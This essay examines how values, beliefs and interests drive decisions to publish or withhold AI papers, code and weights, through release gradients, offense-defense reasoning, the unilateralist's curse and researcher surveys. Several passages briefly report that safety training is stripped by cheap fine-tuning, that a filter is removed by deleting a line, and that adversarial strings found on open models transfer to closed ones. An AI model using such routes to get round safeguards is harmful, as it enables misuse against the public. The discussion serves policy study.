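# How values about openness shape decisions to release or withhold AI research and models

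## What can be shared in AI, and how values differ from beliefs and interests

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people outside a laboratory access to its papers, code, data and trained models. Some groups publish everything, including their training text, while others sell answers from a model that no outsider can inspect. Advocates of openness argue that it spreads knowledge and prevents the concentration of power, and advocates of restriction argue that it keeps dangerous tools away from people who would misuse them. Many researchers accept both arguments, and the companies that make the decisions also have money at stake.

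In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) called personal values "a large factor" in decisions to release or withhold AI work, but she based this on one earlier paper and made no measurements of her own. The claim is hard to check because someone with no particular feelings about openness may still have good reasons to publish or to refuse. The first step in checking it is to identify what can be published.

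### What an AI project produces

To train a model, a developer runs a program, called the training code, on a large body of data. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. The weights hold what the model has learned. A second program, the inference code, applies them to whatever a user types in. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma stress in *Untangling AI Openness* that a developer can release one of these parts while withholding another.

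A paper on its own gives the reader the idea. A well-funded group can use it to try to rebuild the model independently, and the work goes faster if the paper includes the training settings and the record of how the model's error fell. Training code removes much of the remaining guesswork. Data helps builders train a new model and helps auditors learn what went into the old one. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this in a closed one. Evaluation results (the developer's own measurements of what the model can do and where it fails) help readers judge the risks without giving them a new capability, though readers who cannot run the model have to trust the measurements.

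Most of the argument is about weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without permission and alter it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. A hospital could use this to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to a company. Other users fine-tune to remove the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. A third team removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so closed models can have the same weakness, although a developer can shut down such a service.

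People who have a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that even when compressed, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer. Publishing the weights of a very large model therefore lets companies, universities and states run it on their own machines, while everyone else uses it mainly through rented ones.

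Developers have different reasons for withholding different parts of an AI system. Solaiman sorts the parts into the model itself, the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (training data, documentation, evaluation results) and the material that helps them replicate it (the technical paper, training code, settings). Companies may withhold the risk material over privacy, consent or intellectual property, and the replication material over competition, intellectual property or misuse. Of these reasons, only misuse concerns harm from the technology. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to describe the training data, citing competition. Anthropic keeps its weights private but publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. Coding either company as simply "open" or "closed" would therefore leave out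 some of the variation that a study of release decisions is meant to explain.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged releases along a gradient of six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to take back |
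| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first, stronger ones later | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only the stages still to come |
| Hosted access | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | Weights to run and alter | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

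These levels are not strictly ordered. Staged release is a schedule rather than a level of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable. Developers can also restrict any of the middle levels to approved applicants. This works reasonably well for a hosted model but badly for a downloadable one, because researchers can pass the files on to others.

Researchers disagree even about which models belong at the top of the scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, place BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, one step below fully open on a similar scale because its licence forbids certain uses. Solaiman had counted it as fully open. The BigScience researchers published the weights, data and code but tried to rule out harmful applications through the licence, so whether BLOOM counts as fully open depends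 on whether openness includes the freedom to use a model for harm.

Terms for openness in AI differ in how much they require a developer to share. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds. Open-source AI is a narrower term for models released with weights, code and enough information about the data for others to study, alter and rebuild them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of "open source" for ordinary software, has issued a formal definition for AI. Companies use the term more loosely. Meta called its Llama models open source while withholding the training data and training code, and it required any firm with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Critics call this openwashing. Nobel and colleagues point out that the label can bring legal benefits, since the European Union's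 AI Act regulates some models with openly licensed weights more lightly without requiring developers to release the training data.

The rows of the table differ most in the last column. With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's own machines, so the developer can block a user, add a filter, fix a fault or switch the model off. Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, after users showed that it could produce disinformation. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, the developer can't switch the model off and usually doesn't know who is running it, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management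 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. This account is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, co-wrote the framework.

Because of this asymmetry, observers can infer more from a release than from a refusal. Publishing weights can't be undone, so it is fairly good evidence that the publisher was willing to accept the consequences. People who withhold weights may only be delaying, because they would like to publish but want another six months of testing. Withheld weights can also leak. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days after hosted access opened.

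### Three traditions of sharing and withholding

The oldest set of values about sharing comes from science. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) identified four norms that scientists treat as binding, one of which he called "communism", meaning common ownership. Findings belong to the community, discoverers can claim only recognition for them, and secrecy is the opposite of the norm. Merton's example of a violator is the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but still thought he had failed in a duty. Scientists do not always follow this norm. Mallick, in *Counter Norms*, describes a rival norm of secrecy, under which researchers protect their newest results until they have secured the publication or the patent.

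Free software starts instead from the rights of the user. Its best-known advocate, the programmer Richard Stallman, holds that users should be free to run, study, modify and share the programs they depend on. This view grew out of hacker culture, in the older sense of programmers who took systems apart to see how they worked and shared what they built. The movement wrote its ethic into licences. A "copyleft" licence obliges anyone who distributes an altered version to share it on the same terms, while a permissive licence requires little more than credit. A good paper would satisfy Merton's norm, but Stallman's principle requires sharing the working program, which in AI suggests releasing the weights. Nobel and colleagues warn against assuming that every modern release reflects the old ethic. In a 2020 survey of open-source contributors, nearly half said their employers paid them for the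 work.

The precautionary tradition belongs to fields where findings can lead to deaths. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues not to publish their results on uranium fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Merton later added a footnote to his essay saying that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens have since had similar arguments. The shared idea is that the duty to publish has exceptions, which researchers should look for before they publish. In AI this takes the form of staged release and pre-publication review, a serious discussion of possible harm before a paper or model is released.

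Two people can both sincerely value openness and still disagree about a release, because they give openness different weight. The philosopher Santana, in *The Value of Openness in Open Science*, treats openness as one scientific value that researchers have to weigh against others, such as accuracy, fruitfulness and social usefulness. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, takes a similar view. In its 2021 recommendation, it calls for access to knowledge to be "as open as possible" but accepts limits for national security and confidentiality. Santana goes further and argues that maximum openness can be bad for knowledge itself, because scientists who communicate everything at once may, in some conditions, settle too early on a wrong answer.

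### Values, beliefs and interests

A value is what someone holds to be good, a belief is what they think is true, and an interest is what they stand to gain. Suppose a start-up's three directors all vote to publish the weights of its best model. The first thinks it wrong for a handful of companies to control a technology that everybody will need. The second has no strong opinion about that, but thinks the model's marginal risk (the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it) is close to zero. The third expects free weights to bring in customers for paid support. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell that the first director acted on a value, the second on a belief and the third on an interest.

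A belief alone doesn't motivate anyone. The second director also wants to avoid harm, as nearly everyone does. Her belief explains her vote in the sense that someone with the same wants who thought the danger was greater would have voted no. The directors would no longer all agree if circumstances changed. Good evidence that the model helped people make pathogens would change the second director's vote, and a collapse in the market for support would change the third's. The first might still vote yes in both cases, depending on how she ranks spreading power against safety.

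Advocates mix values, beliefs and interests. Nathan Lambert, who has built fully open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), explains his support for openness in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*. He fears that AI will concentrate power, and he thinks sudden, runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely. Someone who shared his fear but thought runaway growth likely could reasonably want model weights withheld. Lambert also observes that someone could reach his position purely from a wish for economic growth, and that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a vocal supporter of open source, has a financial stake in open source.

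Merton also observed that once a community enforces a norm, scientists have a practical reason to follow it as well as a moral one, because their peers punish those who break it. Publishing serves both an academic's conscience and career, so ordinary academic publishing is poor evidence about values. Values and interests can overlap in companies too. Nobel and colleagues count recruitment among Meta's gains from opening Llama, since researchers like to be able to talk about their work. If that is right, researchers' values gave Meta a business reason to release Llama, so values and interest were not separate explanations for the release.

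Three tests can help to separate a value from its rivals, though none of them is conclusive alone.

One test of whether a value shaped a decision is whether the decider acted against their own interests. A company that gives up revenue it could clearly have earned, or a researcher who forgoes credit for a discovery, has some other motive. The test is hard to apply because it requires identifying every interest involved. A company that gives away a model that was expensive to train may still benefit by attracting recruits, getting free improvements from outside developers and hurting rivals who charge for their models. The test also doesn't show which value was at work. Cavendish gave up fame by keeping quiet about his discoveries, but nobody thinks he did it to protect the public.

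Another test is whether people with the same information chose differently. If two groups hold comparable models and have read the same studies of misuse but make opposite decisions, the facts available to them cannot fully explain the difference. This test is limited because people draw different beliefs from the same facts and seldom have identical interests. Joliot-Curie, for example, may have expected someone else to publish the fission results, and his laboratory stood to lose the credit if it waited. The comparison is persuasive only when the groups stand to gain similar things and have said what they expected to happen.

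The remaining test is whether a person's choice changed when their values did. In principle this test is the most direct, because it compares the same person before and after. It needs evidence of the change in values that is separate from the change in conduct, such as a letter, an interview or a dated statement of principle; otherwise the argument is circular. Lambert, for example, writes that openness is still his top value, but that he no longer rushes every result out, because Ai2's models now have real users and supporting them takes time. An observer who inferred his values from his release schedule would wrongly conclude that they had changed.

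### Open and closed models at the end of 2026

The strongest commercial models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer theirs through apps and APIs and keep the weights private, although OpenAI began publishing some open-weight models again in 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, whose website hosts models for download, as the main American companies on the open side. Meta's position is less certain than it was, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, publish the weights of very capable models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Most of these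 releases leave out the training data and code. Models that include them come mainly from non-profit and volunteer groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI.

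## The argument between spreading power and limiting harm

People on both sides of the argument about AI openness fear that someone will use a powerful technology against everyone else, so concern about safety doesn't determine which side a person takes. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many of them feared concentrated power.

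### The case for openness

Nobody elected the companies that build the most capable AI models. If only a few firms hold the weights, those firms decide who may use AI, at what price and for what purposes. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave this argument as his reason for publishing the image generator Stable Diffusion: "We trust people, and we trust the community". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) quotes him and adds the economic argument that smaller firms building on free models could keep some of the profits that would otherwise go to a handful of technology companies. Bengio and colleagues point to benefits for people whom commercial developers tend to neglect. Speakers of a minority language, for instance, can adapt an open-weight model to it without paying to train one from scratch.

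In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to an extreme case, the creation of AI far more capable than any human. He thought that if developers had shared their algorithms and code along the way, several groups would probably reach that point at about the same time, and no single group could easily keep the benefits for itself. He also thought a believable promise to share would make the competition less intense, because a developer who expects to benefit even from a rival's success has less reason to put speed before safety.

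Open weights spread the power to use and adapt a model, but the ability to build the next one stays with whoever can pay for the chips, data and staff. Seger and colleagues argue that a release can even strengthen the company behind it, because the company can easily add outsiders' improvements to its products. Bostrom's conclusion was mixed. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power will lead, and that mostly depends on existing wealth. But if the last step toward advanced AI turns out to be a clever idea, a small unknown group could take it.

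Another argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that developers miss. Bostrom argued that this might improve safety more than performance, because developers soon notice when a system fails at a task but can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. Seger and colleagues agree that outside scrutiny matters but doubt that it always requires public weights. People can report ordinary bugs in a closed service, and developers can give selected researchers the deeper access needed for other work, such as studying how a model's internal numbers produce its answers.

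Giving access only to selected researchers is a problem because the developer selects them. Seger and colleagues expect laboratories to favour collaborators who support their market interests, and suggest that an independent body decide who gets access. The argument from scrutiny is therefore a strong case for access that developers do not control, but a weaker one for letting everybody download the weights.

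Bostrom also judged each kind of openness separately. He thought that sharing safety techniques was almost certainly good, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. His doubts were about sharing code and scientific ideas.

### The case for restriction

Restriction is meant mainly to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues describe how little some safeguards do once a model is public. Stable Diffusion's safety filter was a separate step in the program that ran the model, so a user could remove it by deleting one line of code. Seger and colleagues also estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training its largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour, and for some crimes an attacker might need only a few good answers.

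Releasing a model can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed the research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that it was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models. Seger and colleagues based their case for restriction on models they expected soon, and did not think the models of 2023 had crossed the threshold for the most extreme harms.

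Open-weight models have improved much since then. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how in dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Advocates of restriction can cite this as evidence that open-weight models now hold dangerous knowledge. Advocates of openness can reply that releasing another one added little risk, since DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open-weight models scored about as well. The test scores also can't show whether anyone could turn the answers into a weapon.

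Developers cannot recall published weights, and Seger and colleagues explain why releasing corrected versions may not help much. Ordinary software updates usually protect the person who installs them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something the user could do. The users who most need the update therefore have the least reason to install it. The number of copies makes this worse, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that users download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from a single website.

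Bostrom's main worry was racing between developers. Suppose a developer has finished a very powerful system and needs six more months to build and test a way to control it. A developer two years ahead of its rivals has time to do this. If openness has left the rivals only weeks behind, a careful developer that waits will lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful one. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

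This argument is more about shared ideas and code than the weights of a finished model, and Bostrom supported it with reasoning rather than data. It also depends on when the sharing happens. He noted that ideas published long before the critical period would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could publish early and close later. But a project that can still close cannot credibly promise to share the most powerful systems, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

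Part of Bostrom's analysis depends directly on values, so two people could accept all of his predictions and still disagree about whether to publish. He expected openness to speed up progress somewhat, which matters a lot to someone who gives priority to people alive now, since some of them would otherwise die before the benefits arrived. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, and Bostrom thought the effects of a tighter race looked bad on that view.

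### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, usually after warning the software's maker. Defenders of open AI research have borrowed their reasoning that attackers will discover a weakness anyway and that publication helps everyone else prepare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that reasoning works for AI. The balance is between how much a piece of knowledge helps people who want to cause harm and how much it helps people trying to prevent it.

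In their framework, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves or can't understand and apply it. Defenders gain more if publication brings many new people to the problem, if a good defence exists, and if that defence can reach everybody who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws do well on these criteria because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

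Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is of limited help. The team that built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. To detect false voices, a telephone company might also have to monitor everyone's calls.

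From this they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out economic growth, scientific progress and public control over laboratories, so a publication that harms security could still be worthwhile overall. Their AI examples were mostly fake text and fake voices. The case for openness may be stronger for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch them.

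The people most affected by a publication are those who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these people differ for each part of a project. A new scientific idea helps skilled groups that had not thought of it. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models are so demanding to run. Those groups are also the most likely to have other ways of getting a similar model.

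*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this last point mathematically. It assumes that each group without access to a withheld AI model tries to build a substitute, steal one or use a foreign release, and succeeds at a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the AI model would give a group a capability worth *q*, releasing it adds an expected q × e^(−λt) after *t* years, because the release makes a difference only to groups that would still be waiting.

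Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a similar model. If the model is equally useful to both groups, then after one year release adds about 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders. With these numbers, withholding the model holds back defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at. But casual attackers have almost no other way to get a similar model, so release gives them nearly all of *q*.

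Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31%, hosted or restricted access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. Safeguards that experts can remove still helped in many cases because they deterred casual attackers.

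These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, and Commey makes clear that they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Restricted access won only 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38% when it was in the highest. Allowing all the inputs to vary more widely also raised its share, to 32%. Giving defenders a head start does not always work. In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy the AI model slowly and attackers quickly find a substitute, so a full year of early access gives only an 11% chance that the protection is in place first. A laboratory that knew these rates and costs could use Commey's model to choose a policy, but all the values in it are assumptions rather than measurements.

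### Where the disagreement comes from

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, includes principles on both sides of the argument. One is that restricting publication is prudent when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Another is that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) used this conflict in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* to ask why researchers who accept both principles disagree about what to publish.

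They accept that some disagreement comes from basic values. A researcher who treats openness as a fundamental principle may reject any restriction, whatever its effects. But they suspect that most disagreement comes from beliefs, and they identify three kinds.

- **The size of the harms.** People differ over how likely and how serious misuse would be, and over how much harm restriction would do by leaving AI in the hands of a few rich groups and countries.
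- **Whether withholding works.** A sceptic expects another group to publish something similar soon. Others think that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.
- **Future needs.** Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want the field to practise caution now, even on models that are fairly harmless. Someone who thinks such systems are far off will see little point in this.

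If Whittlestone and Ovadya are right, better evidence should reduce the disagreement, but they presented their view as a hypothesis and did not survey researchers to test it. Beliefs and values are also harder to separate than their distinction suggests. To compare the harm of a wave of fraud with the harm of a few companies controlling AI, a person has to decide how bad each is, which no experiment can settle.

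The same difficulty affects compromise proposals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers release weights only when a model meets concrete, testable safety criteria. These tests could settle some disputes about what a model can do, but somebody would still have to choose the passing score, and people who worry more about concentrated power would accept more risk of misuse.

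### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how values and beliefs combine. Suppose that releasing a model would spread power in a way worth 10 arbitrary units and cause 8 units of harm through misuse. A person releases the model if they count more benefit than harm.

| How the person judges the release | Benefit counted | Harm counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives benefit and harm equal weight | 10 | 8 | Release |
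| Gives harm double weight | 10 | 16 | Withhold |
| Gives harm double weight, but counts only a quarter of it because others will release a similar model | 10 | 4 | Release |
| Gives harm double weight, and counts only a quarter of both harm and benefit | 2.5 | 4 | Withhold |

The people in the first two rows agree on the facts and differ only in how much they care about harm. The person in the third row cares about harm as much as the person in the second, but reaches the opposite decision because they believe most of the harm will happen anyway.

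The last row shows the error in the usual form of the "someone else will do it" argument, which reduces the estimated harm of a release but not the benefit. If another group is about to publish a similar model, that group will spread most of the power as well as cause most of the harm, so both estimates should normally be reduced. When both shrink by the same proportion, the comparison again favors withholding.

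The argument can still succeed if the harm and benefit attributable to release shrink by different amounts. Commey's model describes how that might happen. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a comparable model while the volunteers who maintain free software have to wait for a public one. In that case, most of the harm would happen even without a release, but most of the benefit would not. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs evidence about who would get a substitute and how soon, not just a general belief that progress is inevitable.

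Even an equal discount makes the decision matter less. Withholding is better by 6 units in the second row of the table but by only 1.5 in the last. Suppose publication would also bring the developer 2 units of credit or income. This private gain doesn't shrink in the same way, because it goes to whoever publishes. It would change the decision in the last row but not in the second. Private gain can therefore more easily sway people who believe that their choice makes little difference to the world.

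Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should ignore what others might publish in the future and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because the other nine will, all of the harm happens and every group can say that it added little. A common rule avoids this. They still allow researchers to consider whether attackers would make the discovery on their own, since no publication rule can prevent that.

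The weakness of their proposal is that no laboratory controls the whole field. If a rival is going to publish next month anyway, a laboratory that follows the rule gives up the benefits of its own release and prevents very little harm. The rule makes the most sense where groups might follow each other's example or can make an agreement.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can also overlook the total risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can build up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. If each release raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before, ten releases raise it by 63%.

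### When one group can decide for everyone

The example so far has a single decision-maker. In practice, several groups often hold similar models, and any one of them can make the technology public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even when every group means well.

Suppose ten groups have a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each studies the question carefully but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 65%. With twenty groups, it rises to about 88%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N for *N* groups that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake.

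In this example, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. This is a problem even though none of the groups is selfish or careless and their average judgement may be very good. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always made the same mistakes together, the chance of a release would be 10%. The true figure for groups like these is probably in between.

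Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. A group could share its evidence with the others, or hold a vote and accept the result. In the example with ten groups, a majority would wrongly favour release in only about one case in 7,000. A group that cannot talk to the others can still ask why nobody else has released the model, and demand stronger evidence before doing so. In one version of their mathematical model, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the value is above zero, but each of four groups should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

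Such a rule could also stop people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he should not, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many important advances began with people who defied general opinion. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could also include people who are not able to act.

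If only the companies with frontier AI models can vote on a release, a majority vote gives the decision to the organisations whose power advocates of openness want to reduce. Several of these companies would also lose money if a rival gave away a comparable model. A majority against release would therefore reflect their interests as well as their judgement of the risks.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further in defending people who act alone. It argues that society already discourages them heavily, through lost funding, lost promotions and sometimes prison, and that another rule against them would slow progress in most fields. It also argues that people who want a researcher to hold back should explain the specific harm they expect. One commenter added that the mathematics assumes everyone has the same idea of the common good. If nine groups mostly fear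 misuse and the tenth mostly fears concentrated power, the tenth may release a model without having misjudged anything.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016), a researcher at Oxford, accepted the mathematics but thought that existing institutions often solve the problem. In his example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on even if others would not, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. Published weights have no later trial at which someone can stop them. The case for conformity is therefore fairly strong for a model that might help to cause a catastrophe, but much weaker for an ordinary model, where a mistake would do limited damage and developers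 could learn from it before the next release.

### What the arguments predict about real decisions

These arguments lead to testable predictions. A laboratory that withholds a model only because it fears misuse should become more willing to publish once a rival has released something equally capable, since its own release would then add less harm. If it still withholds the model, it may be protecting its income or following a rule of the kind Shevlane and Dafoe propose. An observer would therefore need to know whether it had announced such a rule beforehand.

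Under the unilateralist's curse, open-weight models should become more common as more groups learn to build capable models, even if no group changes its mind about openness. Their growing number is therefore poor evidence that the field values openness more than it used to. What most laboratories do with comparable models is better evidence of a typical laboratory's values than whether the public can download one.

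As with the three directors who all voted to publish, a release alone does not show why someone chose it. In the worked example, a person who gives harm equal weight publishes the model, and so does a person who gives it double weight but expects others to publish anyway. Asking both people why would help if they answered honestly and understood their own motives.

The arguments also mostly leave out money. Commey calculates what would be best for society as a whole. He gives a separate formula for a private laboratory, which would weigh its profit against only the share of the harm it takes into account. If that share is zero, the laboratory will choose whichever option is more profitable. It could still publicly justify a release by citing concentrated power, or a refusal by citing misuse.

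## Surveys of what researchers think should be shared

The same release decision can come from a value, a belief or an interest, so several teams have asked AI researchers directly what they think others should share. Surveys reach many people who never decide whether to release a large model, and they can separate opinions about papers from opinions about model weights. Their main weakness is that respondents give up nothing by stating a view.

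### The 2019 survey of conference authors

The most detailed survey dates from autumn 2019, when a research team wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team received 524 replies, a response rate of 17%. It asked about publication because of the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2, which was then under way.

The team asked respondents to rate each part of a research project separately on a six-level scale, where the strongest answer was that researchers must share it every time. For a high-level description of the methods, 84% gave that answer, compared with 22% for the trained model.

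These answers fit Merton's scientific norm better than Stallman's free-software principle, under which the working program would matter most. Most authors in 2019 seem to have thought that researchers owed the community an account of their methods but had some discretion over whether to share the model. The other 78% did not necessarily want to keep models private, since that group would include anyone who thought researchers should share nearly every model but could withhold a dangerous one.

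Of the respondents, 59% supported pre-publication review, in which researchers discuss possible harm before publishing. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% must have thought that researchers should do this and also always describe their methods (84 + 59 − 100 = 43). This is fairly good evidence that many researchers hold both values. The two views come from different traditions, but they are compatible because a review can end in publication.

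Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review, and so were those who gave safety a higher priority. The second result explains little, because wanting more attention to safety and wanting a discussion of harm before publication are nearly the same attitude. The first result is more interesting. Reading about misuse may change what people believe about the danger, and so their view of publication, or people who were already worried may have sought out the literature. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish these explanations.

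### Majorities for and against open models

None of the later surveys described here repeats the 2019 questions about sharing, so they can't show whether opinions have changed. Two of them included questions about open models, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, from researchers working in 92 countries. Most respondents agreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source".

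A year earlier, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had surveyed a much smaller group for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, to respond to 50 statements. The experts came from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, and 51 replied. Of those, 84% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open-sourcing them is "sufficiently safe".

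A researcher could agree with both statements if they think that today's models are safe enough to publish and that a developer could show this. Schuett and colleagues first labelled the second statement "no open-sourcing" and later changed the label to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to prevent misunderstanding. The condition leaves open how much safety is sufficient and who judges the demonstration, and advocates of openness disagree with advocates of restriction on both points.

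Neither team explained what it meant by "open-source". O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined because people in AI dispute its meaning, and they warn that the answers depend on how each respondent understood it. Some may have been thinking of downloadable weights, and others of a model released with its code and data. This difference matters for their own results on training data. Only one in four respondents thought that companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted creators to have a right to refuse or to give permission first. The question was about training on the data, not publishing it. But having to get permission for every text would make it harder for a developer to assemble a dataset that others could rebuild, so some respondents may have wanted both open-source models and rules that make full openness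 more difficult.

Schuett and colleagues' statements are more helpful when compared with one another, because the same small group responded to them. Fifty-one people responded to most of the statements below, and 37 to 39 responded to the two about publishing safety information.

| What AGI companies should do | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Review the potential harms of research internally before publishing it | 98.0% | 2.0% |
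| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92.2% | 3.9% |
| Publish their strategies for making systems safe | 89.7% | 0% |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details | 86.5% | 2.7% |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 84.3% | 5.9% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is safe | 84.3% | 13.7% |
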